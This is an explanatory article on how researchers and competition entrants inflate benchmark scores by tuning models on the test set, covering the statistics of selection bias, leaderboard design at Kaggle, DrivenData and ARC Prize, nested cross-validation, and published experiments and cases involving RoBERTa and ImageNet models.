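# Overfitting to the Test Set in AI Competitions and Benchmarks, and How Organisers Guard Against It

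## What a test set measures and how a competition uses one

In a machine-learning competition, entrants build AI systems for the same task, and an organiser ranks the systems by their scores on data that the entrants did not use to build them. A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, often for years. This way of comparing systems took hold in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA had heard big promises about machine translation and object recognition, and it needed to know whether the work it funded was making progress. It began publishing data for building systems, then scoring the systems on data that their builders had not seen.

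### Training, validation and test data

Most systems that enter such contests learn from examples. An image classifier starts as a formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the correct labels on a collection of pictures called the training set. A high score on the training set means little, because a large system can memorise it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 40 models on the same cases later used to score them, and every model got at least 98.9% right.

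Training sets a model's parameters, but the builder chooses its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the number of training steps, and the random seed that fixes the parameters' starting values. To choose them, builders usually train several versions with different settings and compare them on a validation set, which is separate from the training data. In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, each search tried 30 combinations of settings. Some texts, including the University of Cambridge course notes page *Dataset splitting*, call the validation set a "development set".

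The winning version's validation score is a poor final estimate because the builder picked that version for its high score (selection bias, covered in the next section). So the builder keeps back a third portion of the data, the test set, and runs the finished system on it, ideally only once, according to the Cambridge notes.

The builder uses a test set to estimate a system's true accuracy, which cannot be observed directly. This is the share of cases the system would get right over the whole population from which the test cases came. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same relationship in terms of errors, where the empirical error, averaged over the test set, estimates the expected error, averaged over the population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction for language models in *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement that separates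 "benchmark accuracy", on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", across all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about all such questions has to allow for chance in which ones were included in the test.

### How precise a test score is

That luck has a known size. Suppose a system has true accuracy *p*, written as a fraction, and the organiser picks *n* test cases at random. Each case is then like a toss of a biased coin. The system gets it right with probability *p*, and the result, counted as 1 or 0, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The square root of what remains is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured score typically lands from the true accuracy:

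standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Evaluators do not know *p*, so they use the measured score in its place. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, does this.

For a system that scores 80% on 1,000 cases, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95 times in 100, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. With a hundred times as many cases (100,000), the standard error is a tenth as large, about 0.13 points, and the range narrows to between 79.75% and 80.25%.

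Scores on small test sets have wide margins of error. In an example from the Cambridge notes, a student with 1,000 items trains on 900 and tests on 100. The student's method scores 64% and a rival method scores 68%. Each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 4-point gap is weak evidence that the rival method is better.

*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), a manual for competition organisers, recommends as a rule of thumb reserving at least 100/*E* test cases to avoid this, where *E* is the error rate the organiser expects of the winner. An expected error of 10% calls for 1,000 cases, and 1% calls for 10,000. The rule makes the standard error about a tenth of the error rate itself. That is enough to trust the first digit of the winner's error rate, but it may well not be enough to separate the winner from a runner-up half a percentage point behind,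 since at 10% error on 1,000 cases the standard error is almost a full point.

The formula can also be inaccurate when a test is small or its cases are not independent. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluation, advises against the usual standard-error method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. Questions that come in related groups, such as several about the same passage of text, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports standard errors more than three times larger once the calculation accounts for this grouping.

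### The condition behind the estimate

The coin-toss argument and the arithmetic above hold only if the system does not depend on the test cases, so its builder must not know the particular cases that will score it. A program that only stores the test questions and their answers would score 100%, with a calculated standard error of √(1 × 0/*n*) = 0, but it would be useless on anything new. A larger test set would not expose the problem if the program stored the added questions and answers too.

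Freiesleben and Zezulka require a test set to be independent of the models, randomly sampled from one population, and large enough. An organiser can ensure random sampling and sufficient size before the contest opens. Independence is harder to protect because entrants can destroy it later, even without seeing the answers, since a score reveals information about the test cases. Researchers at Google made this point in a 2015 post, *The reusable holdout*. Once a team changes its model in response to a score on the held-back data, the model depends on that data, and the team's score can keep rising while its performance on new cases does not.

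### The course of a competition

Competitions give out test-set scores all the time, and much of their format is meant to manage the consequences. The organiser normally begins by releasing a training set with answers and a test set without them. On Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that hosts many of these contests, the rules limit how many submissions a team can make per day and how many final solutions it can choose, according to a handbook from the publisher Packt.

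Teams submit an entry, see its score, revise it and submit again. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, about ten per team, to ARC Prize, an annual contest in solving abstract visual puzzles.

The score a team sees comes from only part of the test data. Kaggle splits the test set in two, usually at random but by date for time-series forecasting, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. One part is used for the public leaderboard, which ranks teams while the competition runs. The other is used for the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until the deadline and then decides the final ranking. In the classic format, entrants receive all the test cases together and do not know which part each one belongs to.

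DrivenData, which runs competitions on social problems, generally uses a third to a half of the test data for the public leaderboard, according to a staff member's post in the forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* In that competition the final score covered the entire test set, so the public cases counted again. In another thread, *Test set size and final submission selection*, an entrant called Adilours wanted to work out the standard error of their public score, but DrivenData declined to give either the number of test cases or the split. Withholding these details makes cheating a little harder, but it also prevents honest entrants from calculating that error.

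Platforms also differ in which submission counts as final. Some have teams choose their final entries before seeing any private scores. DrivenData automatically counts each team's best private result, so the hidden data are used both to select the entry and to rank it. Escalante and colleagues recommend a stricter design with two phases. In the development phase, teams make many submissions and see a public leaderboard. In the final phase, each team makes a single submission, which is scored on a separate, fresh test set.

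The 2026 ARC Prize followed this sequence, opening on March 25, closing to submissions on November 2 and announcing results on December 4. In its ARC-AGI-2 track, a system must produce a grid of coloured cells for each task and gets two attempts to match the correct grid exactly. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the track uses 120 "semi-private" tasks for the running leaderboard and another 120 private tasks for the final scoring. The organisers consider the semi-private tasks less secure because they have already passed through commercial AI services.

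Teams had to publish their code before receiving their private scores, and prizes were subject to review by ARC Prize's technical team. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the track with 91.25% on the private tasks. Four teams passed the 85% threshold and shared a $150,000 bonus. With only 120 tasks, the standard error of a score near 85% is about 3 points, though that estimate is itself rough for such a small set. An entry whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would have had about an even chance of earning a share of the bonus.

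### Submitting predictions and submitting code

In the simplest format, entrants run their systems themselves and upload a file with a prediction for each test case, which the organiser compares with the answers. This requires little work from the organiser, but the organiser sees only the predictions and cannot tell from the file whether a program produced them all or a person filled in some by hand.

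In a code competition, the entrant uploads a program and the organiser runs it, so the organiser can keep the test inputs hidden too. Escalante and colleagues distinguish contests where the platform only tests a model the entrant has already trained from those where it also trains the model. They write that academic organisers tend to prefer code submissions because every entry then runs on the same hardware. But large models have made training on the platform impractical, so entrants now often train on their own machines and submit the trained model.

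Hardware limits affect what the ranking measures. ARC Prize takes entries as Kaggle notebooks (documents of runnable code) and cuts off internet access during scoring, so an entry cannot call a commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Fitting a model of 176 billion parameters within those limits required removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at three bits per number. A score from such a contest estimates accuracy under those limits, and the same methods might rank differently with more computing power.

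### Competitions and standing benchmarks

A competition has a deadline and an organiser who holds the answers. After the deadline, nobody can look at the private scores and try again. A standing benchmark may have neither safeguard. Researchers can test each new system on it, and in many cases they can download the answers along with the questions.

According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. One example in the essay is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, on which more than 15,000 papers have reported results. Researchers could run more than one evaluation for each paper, and the count excludes unpublished runs.

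Some standing benchmarks do withhold answers. GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, keeps its test labels on a server. Fregonara and colleagues found that, as a side effect, researchers commonly tune their systems on GLUE's development portion and then report their results on the same portion. Similarly, the "validation" portion of ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark, generally serves as the test set. Readers of such papers need to know whether anyone used the data to choose between versions of the system before reporting a score on it, and they cannot rely on the label to find out.

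An organiser can run both formats at once. Alongside its 2025 contest, ARC Prize kept an open leaderboard on the semi-private tasks, which allowed internet access and had looser limits on computing. Results there earned no prize money.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong ranking

The other entrants lose most directly, in prize money and recognition. Most never win anything and, as Escalante and colleagues put it, are in effect donating their time, so a fair ranking is a large part of what an organiser owes them.

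People who use the winning method may never learn that anything went wrong. Fregonara and colleagues warn that a distorted ranking can lead someone to deploy the wrong model. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts that policymakers might use to choose a forecasting system. An agency that trusted a faulty ranking could get worse forecasts than a lower-ranked system would produce, and an accuracy figure too unreliable for planning.

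Tuning a method on the test set can inflate its published score and harm later researchers for years, because a new method generally has to beat the best published score before reviewers take it seriously. Researchers who kept the test set out of their tuning then have to beat an inflated score. Fregonara and colleagues point out that this makes careful work harder to publish.

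## Why tuning on the test set makes the reported score too high

Test-set tuning means using scores on a test set to choose a system's hyperparameters or pick between its versions, and then reporting the winner's score on that same test set. If a builder compares 50 versions on one set of data and reports the winner's score on another, the first set is serving as a validation set, even if it is labelled a test set.

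Tuning on the test set makes the reported score too high on average, even if nobody cheats, the organiser drew the test cases at random, and no version of the model trained on any of them.

### The argument

If one version of a system is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, its score equals its true accuracy plus a chance error that depends on which cases are in the test set. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, such a score is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it can be too high or too low but is right on average.

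Now suppose the builder scores several versions on the test set and keeps the highest scorer. A version can come top because it is good or because the test set happened to suit it, and the builder cannot tell which from the score alone. Keeping the highest scorer therefore favours versions whose scores are too high by chance. Another edition of the University of Edinburgh notes warns students that a model picked this way will often do worse on future data than on the data used to pick it.

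On any test set, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the version that is truly best. Averaged over all the test sets an organiser might draw, the highest score is therefore at least the best version's true accuracy. The winner cannot have a higher true accuracy than the best version, so its score is on average at least its own true accuracy, and strictly higher whenever luck can change which version wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves this for models scored on the same cases.

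Tuning on the test set makes the reported score too high on average. A particular score can still be too low, for instance if the test set happens to contain unusually hard cases, but this quickly becomes unlikely as more versions are tried if their errors are independent. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, consider *K* equally good settings, each as likely to score above its true accuracy as below it. The chance that the best score is too high is 1 − (1/2)^*K*, which is 97% for five settings.

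The same effect occurs outside machine learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value, choose the top one and are then disappointed.

### How large the bias can be

Let σ be the standard error of each score and *k* the number of versions. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

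expected largest error ≤ σ√(2 ln *k*)

Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the errors need not be independent for this to hold. Let *M* be the largest error and *t* any positive number. Since e^(*tM*) is one of the *k* terms e^(*t* × error), it cannot exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(*t*²σ²/2) for a normal error. So e^(*tM*) averages at most *k*e^(*t*²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms and dividing by *t* shows that *M* averages at most (ln *k*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2. This bound is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *k*)/σ, which gives the formula σ√(2 ln *k*).

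Suppose a builder tries 50 configurations (combinations of settings), all with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, on 1,000 test cases. The standard error is about 1.26 percentage points. By the formula, the expected bias is at most 1.26 × √(2 ln 50) ≈ 3.5 points. If the 50 errors are independent and normal, the largest averages 2.25 standard errors, so the best configuration should score about 82.8%. On fresh data it should score about 80%, like the other 49, so the extra 2.8 points are all selection bias.

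This example treats the 50 errors as independent, which is unrealistic for versions of one system. The versions are all scored on the same test cases, and most of them will probably get the same blurry photograph wrong. Each error can be split into a shared part and a private part. The shared part moves all 50 scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest, and it averages zero. Only the private part produces selection bias. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the private part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 that is 0.4 points, and the bias falls to 2.25 × 0.4 ≈ 0.9 points.

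If two versions are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, one is right and the other wrong on about 32 of the 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about 320. Builders can count these disagreements for their own systems.

The table shows the expected best score on 1,000 test cases when every version has a true accuracy of 80% and the errors in the measured scores are normally distributed.

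| Versions tried | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.1% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% | 84.7% |

The bias grows very slowly with the number of versions. If their errors are independent, picking the best of three versions already adds 1.1 points to the reported score, while going from 50 versions to 1,000 adds only 1.3.

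The overestimate is largest when all the versions have the same true accuracy. The winner's error can never be larger than the largest error in the group, and when all the versions are equally good, the winner is the version with the largest error. If one version is ten points better than the rest, it will win on almost any test set of this size, so picking the winner hardly inflates its score. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results, the overestimate also falls as the true values of the options move further apart.

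A bigger test set also helps, because it reduces σ. With 100,000 cases, the 2.8 points fall to 0.28. De la Pena and colleagues call selection bias "predominantly a small-sample phenomenon", which is true in percentage points. But measured in standard errors, the bias among equally good versions stays at 2.25 however large the test set is, so it still matters when a researcher uses a huge test set to claim a tiny improvement.

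These calculations are for idealised cases. In real experiments with 30 configurations per search, Fregonara and colleagues measured average inflation of 0.08 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and dataset.

### Practices that are easy to confuse with it

Training on the test set is much worse than tuning on it, because a large system can memorise the individual answers. Tuning gives the system far less information about them. Choosing one version out of 50 reveals at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits about the test answers, whereas 1,000 yes-or-no answers can hold 1,000 bits.

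Data leakage between splits means that information about the test cases accidentally gets into training, for example because the same photograph is in both sets. It can happen to a builder who trains only one version. Varma and Simon describe a case from gene-expression research in which researchers used all their samples to pick the genes that best separated two groups of patients, and only then held samples back for testing. The estimated error was close to zero even on data with no real difference between the groups.

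Like tuning on the test set, honest multiple testing involves many comparisons on one dataset, but the analyst corrects for them. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until a colour passes the 5% significance threshold. With 20 colours and no real link, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A careful analyst would divide the threshold by 20, lowering it to 0.25%.

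The same reasoning applies to the 50 configurations. A single system with a true accuracy of 80% would score 82.8% or more only about 1.4% of the time, so a score that high looks like good evidence that a system's true accuracy is above 80%. But among 50 independent systems with the same true accuracy of 80%, the chance that at least one scores that high is about a half. Comparing the configurations is fine as long as the builder reports the top score as the best of 50.

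### Overtuning on a validation set

Moving the search to a validation set keeps it from inflating the test score, but the builder can still tune so hard to the validation set's quirks that the chosen system gets worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They define the leader at any point in a search as the configuration with the best validation score so far, and overtuning as that leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to then.

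Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 24%. After ten tries, the leader has a true error of 20%. After a hundred tries, a new leader has a validation error of 17% but a true error of 22%. The overtuning is the 2-point rise in true error from 20% to 22%, which undoes half of the 4-point gain from the search. The new leader's validation error is also 5 points below its true error, a gap that Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting. They consider this gap unimportant for choosing settings, because the validation score only has to rank the candidates correctly. The gap is the main problem when the validation error is published, because the reported figure is then 5 points too low.

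One analysis covered tuning records from seven earlier collections of experiments, excluding runs where tuning had barely helped. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half their runs. Larger datasets and averaging over several validation splits reduced the problem. Longer searches made it more likely, although the effect levelled off.

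*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that tuning more settings can improve a classifier's validation score but worsen its test error. On 13 benchmarks, it compares a simple variant of a classifier, which has one sensitivity setting for all input features, with a flexible variant, which has a separate setting for each. The flexible variant can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible variant had the better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple variant. The simple variant also had the lower test error on most of the other benchmarks.

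Tuning on the test set may lead a builder to choose a worse system, and that system's reported score will also tend to be too high.

### Borderline cases

Some builders save a copy of the system after each pass through the training data and keep the copy with the best test score. This is test-set tuning, because the number of training steps is a hyperparameter and each saved copy is a different version of the system. The practice is common. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does this with the part of ImageNet that usually serves as the test set. Neighbouring copies make nearly the same errors, so the bias is probably smaller than one would expect from the number of copies.

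Choosing a random seed by its test score is a similar case. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that a seed is a hyperparameter like any other and that builders should tune it on validation data. He also considers a single fixed seed risky, because it can understate what a method can do. So trying 20 seeds is fine, as long as builders use validation data rather than test scores to choose the best one.

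Choosing a prompt for a language model by its test score has the same effect, even though no parameter changes. If a researcher tries 20 wordings of an instruction on the test questions and reports the best score, each wording counts as a separate version. This is easy to overlook because rewording an instruction does not feel like training.

Rerunning a test after fixing a bug is harder to classify. If the builder finds that the program was reading the labels in the wrong order, corrects it and reports the new score regardless of the result, there is no selection. If the builder keeps whichever run scored higher, that is test-set tuning with two versions, which raises the reported score by about 0.7 points in the 1,000-case example if the errors are independent. People also look for bugs mostly after a disappointing score, so even genuine fixes can depend on the test set.

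Settings copied from a paper whose researchers tuned on the test set may inflate a new system's score on that same test set, even if the copier compared no settings. Some of the earlier luck may carry over, especially if the two systems are similar. It seems fair to call this inherited test-set tuning and to mention it in the write-up. On a different, independent test set, the settings are just someone else's reasonable suggestion, and the inherited bias disappears.

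Looking at test inputs without their answers can break the independence of the test set, although it is not test-set tuning, because no score guides a choice. For example, a builder might adjust the system to the average brightness of the test photographs, which would be impossible in a product that has to handle each photograph as it arrives. The same adjustment is legitimate if the task allows systems to see a whole batch of inputs before answering. Labelling the test inputs by hand and training on them is a more serious breach than tuning.

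### "It was only a few settings" and "everyone does it"

Tuning on the test set can inflate the score even when only a few settings are tried, because much of the inflation comes from the first few versions. Fregonara and colleagues checked how many configurations it took before choosing on the test set reliably gave a higher test score than choosing on a validation set. Three were enough on four of their five benchmarks, and the fifth needed about 15.

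The excuse has some merit. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, accepts that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. That fits the arithmetic above, where three versions with errors correlated at 0.9 gain only about 0.3 points. But builders tend to undercount the versions they compare. Three values for each of four settings already make 81 combinations, and few people keep a tally of the versions they tried informally early on.

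Another defence of tuning on the test set is that it is common practice. If every competitor does it, every score is too high, and the inflation may cancel out when we compare them. Fregonara and colleagues defend roughly this view for rankings, based on experiments described in the next section. They do not want to normalise the practice, and they accept that it is unfair to compare a system tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set.

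Cawley and Talbot disagree. They found that the size of the bias depends on the method, and that a biased procedure favours the methods most prone to overfitting during tuning. The inflation therefore does not cancel, so even a study that treats all its methods alike can rank them wrongly. On some of their datasets, the bias was much larger than the differences between the learning algorithms.

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Cawley and Talbot used small datasets and searches that move towards the best validation score, while Fregonara and colleagues gave every model the same search budget of 30 randomly drawn configurations. Entrants in an open competition do not have equal budgets. If one team tries 50 versions and another tries 1,000, the second team gets up to 1.3 extra points in the table above just from trying more versions. Even if the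 ranking is unaffected, the winning score still overstates how accurate the system will be in use.

### What a researcher can do

The simplest remedy is a separate validation set. In the example, the builder picks the best of the 50 configurations on 1,000 validation cases, where it scores about 82.8%. The builder then runs that configuration on the test set, where its expected score is 80%, and reports only the test score.

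This uses up data, which is scarce in some fields. Varma and Simon were writing for researchers with a few dozen tissue samples and thousands of gene measurements for each. Such researchers usually rely on cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, score on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The average is a good estimate of error for a method fixed in advance. But if they do this for many settings and report the lowest average, it tends to underestimate the error.

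To measure this effect, Varma and Simon generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features each and split the samples evenly into two classes that did not differ. No classifier can beat a 50% error rate on such data. They tuned a classifier by cross-validation on each dataset, and its lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. On about a fifth of the datasets, this estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low. When they ran the tuned classifiers on 20,000 new samples, the error was 50%.

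Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts the whole tuning process inside another round of cross-validation:

1. Set one part of the data aside. In this experiment it was a single sample.
2. Tune the settings by ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data only.
3. Train a classifier on all the remaining data with the chosen settings.
4. Score it on the part set aside.
5. Repeat for every part and average the results.

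The held-out part never influences the settings it scores. On the random data, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, which was slightly pessimistic but much closer to the truth. Varma and Simon attributed the pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but one sample fewer should not matter when there is nothing to learn. A likelier cause is that removing a sample leaves its class one sample short, which tilts the classifier towards the other class. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for another type of classifier was 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%.

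*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the same procedure, which is older than its name, to the statistician Mervyn Stone, whose 1974 paper Cawley and Talbot also cite. Cawley and Talbot also insist that researchers redo the tuning from scratch in every fold.

Nested cross-validation has two drawbacks. Each round may choose different settings, so the result describes the tuning procedure as a whole, and the researcher must run that procedure once more on all the data to get a system to use. It also needs far more computation. With ten outer parts, ten inner parts and 50 configurations, it takes 5,000 training runs before the final fits, compared with 50 for a single validation set. This is manageable for a small classifier but impractical for a large language model.

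However researchers tune a system, they should run the final test once and report the result. This rule is hardest to follow when the result is disappointing. If they change the system in response, they need new test data to get an unbiased final score. The formula above also assumes that they fixed all *k* versions before seeing any scores. Choices that depend on earlier scores, which a later section covers, can inflate the result much faster.

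A researcher who has already tuned on the test set can at least disclose it, as Fregonara and colleagues urge. A useful disclosure includes how many versions were tried and which data were used to compare them. A reader who learns that 82.8% was the best score among 50 versions tested on 1,000 cases can work out that selection alone might account for up to 3.5 points.

Publishing all 50 scores would be even better. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior assumption about how much the true values vary. In the example, the 50 scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is what chance alone would produce if all the configurations were equally good. The sensible estimate of the winner's true score is therefore close to the average of all 50, about 80%.

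## How far test-set tuning changes scores and rankings in experiments

To measure the bias in real systems, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among them by validation score with choosing by test score. Choosing by test score raised the average reported accuracy of every model they tried. The ranking hardly changed when they did this for all the models, but when they did it for only one model at a time, that model often overtook others.

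### How the experiment worked

Fregonara and colleagues used five benchmarks. Two of them, CIFAR-10 and a miniature problem called MNIST-1D that is based on handwritten digits, are image tasks. The other three come from GLUE. In RTE a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. On each benchmark they tested eight architectures (model designs), with 30 runs for each. A run had four steps:

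1. Draw a training set at random from the labelled examples, and split the leftover examples evenly into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random configurations and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare the test scores of the two picks.

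Both picks come from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection rule can make their test scores differ. The validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same pool, so the models picked by the two rules should be equally good on average. The average difference in test scores therefore directly measures selection bias.

### How much the scores rose

The table gives the results for the eight architectures on each benchmark. The last two columns show how many models overtook at least one rival, based on average scores over the 30 runs.

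| Benchmark | Test cases per run | Rise in score (points) | Overtook when tuned alone on the test set | Overtook when all were tuned on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

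These rises are smaller than the idealised calculation suggests. If 30 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score should be about two standard errors too high. The average rise was about half a standard error on CIFAR-10 and just under one on MRPC. Shared mistakes and real differences in quality between the configurations probably explain the gap. The two picks had the same test score in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 13% of the MRPC runs. On CIFAR-10, this was nearly always because both rules had chosen the same model.

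Fregonara and colleagues also found that, for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the rise was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's score across runs. They conclude that the inflation is no worse than the noise researchers already accept. That is fair for a single score, but the inflation is a bias, so averaging 30 independent runs leaves it unchanged while making the noise about five times smaller.

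Picking models by their CIFAR-10 test score raised that score by 0.12 points, but the gain disappeared on new data. Fregonara and colleagues ran their chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new pictures that other researchers had collected to imitate the original. The models picked by validation score averaged 86.16% there, and those picked by test score averaged 86.12%. Picking models by their CIFAR-10.1 score gave 86.55%, a rise of about 0.4 points. That rise was about 3.6 times as large as the one on CIFAR-10, probably mostly because CIFAR-10.1 is smaller, which makes its standard error about 3.4 times as large.

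### Equal and unequal tuning

A weaker model overtakes a stronger one if selection inflates its score more than the stronger model's, by a margin larger than the gap between their uninflated scores. For the two best models on RTE, the pretrained language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whether this happens depends on who tunes on the test set.

| Tuned on the test set | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
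| Neither | 73.62% | 73.08% | RoBERTa by 0.54 |
| Both | 74.88% | 74.65% | RoBERTa by 0.23 |
| DeBERTa only | 73.62% | 74.65% | DeBERTa by 1.03 |

When both builders tune their models on the test set, both scores are more than a point too high, but most of the inflation cancels out in the comparison and RoBERTa stays ahead. If only DeBERTa's builder tunes on the test set, only DeBERTa's score is inflated, and it ranks above RoBERTa despite being the weaker model.

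Fregonara and colleagues repeated the unequal comparison for each model in turn, tuning it on the test set and its seven rivals on validation data. Of the 40 models, 18 overtook at least one rival. When they tuned all the models on the test set, only two overtook a rival, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. Each swapped places with the model ranked just above it, which had led by 0.30 points or less, well within the variation between runs. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

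Those rankings average 30 runs, but a competition happens only once. Within single runs, tuning every model on the test set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the benchmark, so an individual leaderboard would usually change somewhere. But more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2, changed order between two runs that used different data splits and were both tuned on validation data.

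The evidence that rankings survive tuning is weaker for close contests. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 models are mostly too far apart for tuning to reorder them. Even unequal tuning let only one model overtake another. On RTE, nearly 15 points separate the best model from the worst, while the leaders of a competition may be a few tenths of a point apart. Equal tuning can also narrow the gaps. On four of the five benchmarks, weaker models tended to gain slightly more, and on RTE the last-placed model gained 2.81 points, compared with 1.26 for the leader.

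In an earlier version of the work, which covered only the two image benchmarks, Fregonara and colleagues wrote that rankings "remain preserved". After adding the language tasks, they changed this to "essentially preserved".

### Limits of the experiment

Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which ignores earlier scores when it draws the next configuration. A person tuning by hand tries settings similar to those that worked, and a Bayesian optimisation program uses past results to predict promising ones. Fregonara and colleagues accept that such methods could inflate scores more. They chose random search because the published cases of test-set tuning they had found also involved trying settings independently of one another.

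The search budget was also small. When they reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations per run, the inflation stayed small compared with the variation between runs. But the rerun used 10,000 test cases instead of 736, which by itself reduces the bias, so it is hard to learn much from it about longer searches.

All five benchmarks are classification tasks. The researchers did not test regression, in which a system predicts a number such as a temperature, but they cite an earlier review suggesting that overfitting may be more severe there.

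### Published models chosen on the data they reported

Fregonara and colleagues found evidence of test-set tuning in the papers and code behind several well-known models. Their image examples involve the "validation" portion of ImageNet. The code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, prints messages labelling this portion the "test" set. Work on ConvNeXt, another image model, and timm, a popular library of image models, includes hyperparameter searches on these same pictures, presented as experiments in their own right.

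Their language examples are BERT and RoBERTa, but the criticism mostly does not apply to BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried four learning rates for each GLUE task and kept the one that scored best on the development set. For the larger of their two models, they also trained several copies with different seeds on the small datasets and kept the best. This is the proper use of a validation set, because their main GLUE results come from the withheld test labels, and they made only one submission to GLUE's server for each model. The criticism can only apply to the results they reported on development data, such as their comparison of model sizes, and even there they averaged five restarts instead of reporting the best.

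The case against RoBERTa is stronger. This model has the same basic design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate for each GLUE task, using the development portion both to compare them and to decide when to stop training. They then reported scores on that same portion, where RoBERTa had the best result on all nine tasks. They reported the median of five seeds, so a lucky seed cannot explain the results, but the choice of settings and stopping point could still have inflated them.

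Liu and colleagues also submitted RoBERTa to the GLUE server, which allows a rough check. On the development data, RoBERTa had beaten XLNet, its closest rival, on all eight tasks for which both had scores. On the withheld test data for those tasks, it won four, tied one and lost three. Selection on the development data may have contributed to the difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the test entries combined several models and used extra techniques for some tasks. RoBERTa still had the highest average on the test leaderboard, 88.5 against XLNet's 88.4, so its high standing did not depend on tuning to the development data.

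### Do competitors ever tune equally?

The fairest comparisons are probably those in which one team trains all the models and gives each the same search budget, as Fregonara and colleagues did. Most published comparisons don't do this. Liu and colleagues, for example, copied their rivals' development scores from the rivals' own papers, and they note that the other methods might also improve with more tuning. Their main finding was that BERT's creators had trained it far too little, so a newer method could beat BERT's published score without being better.

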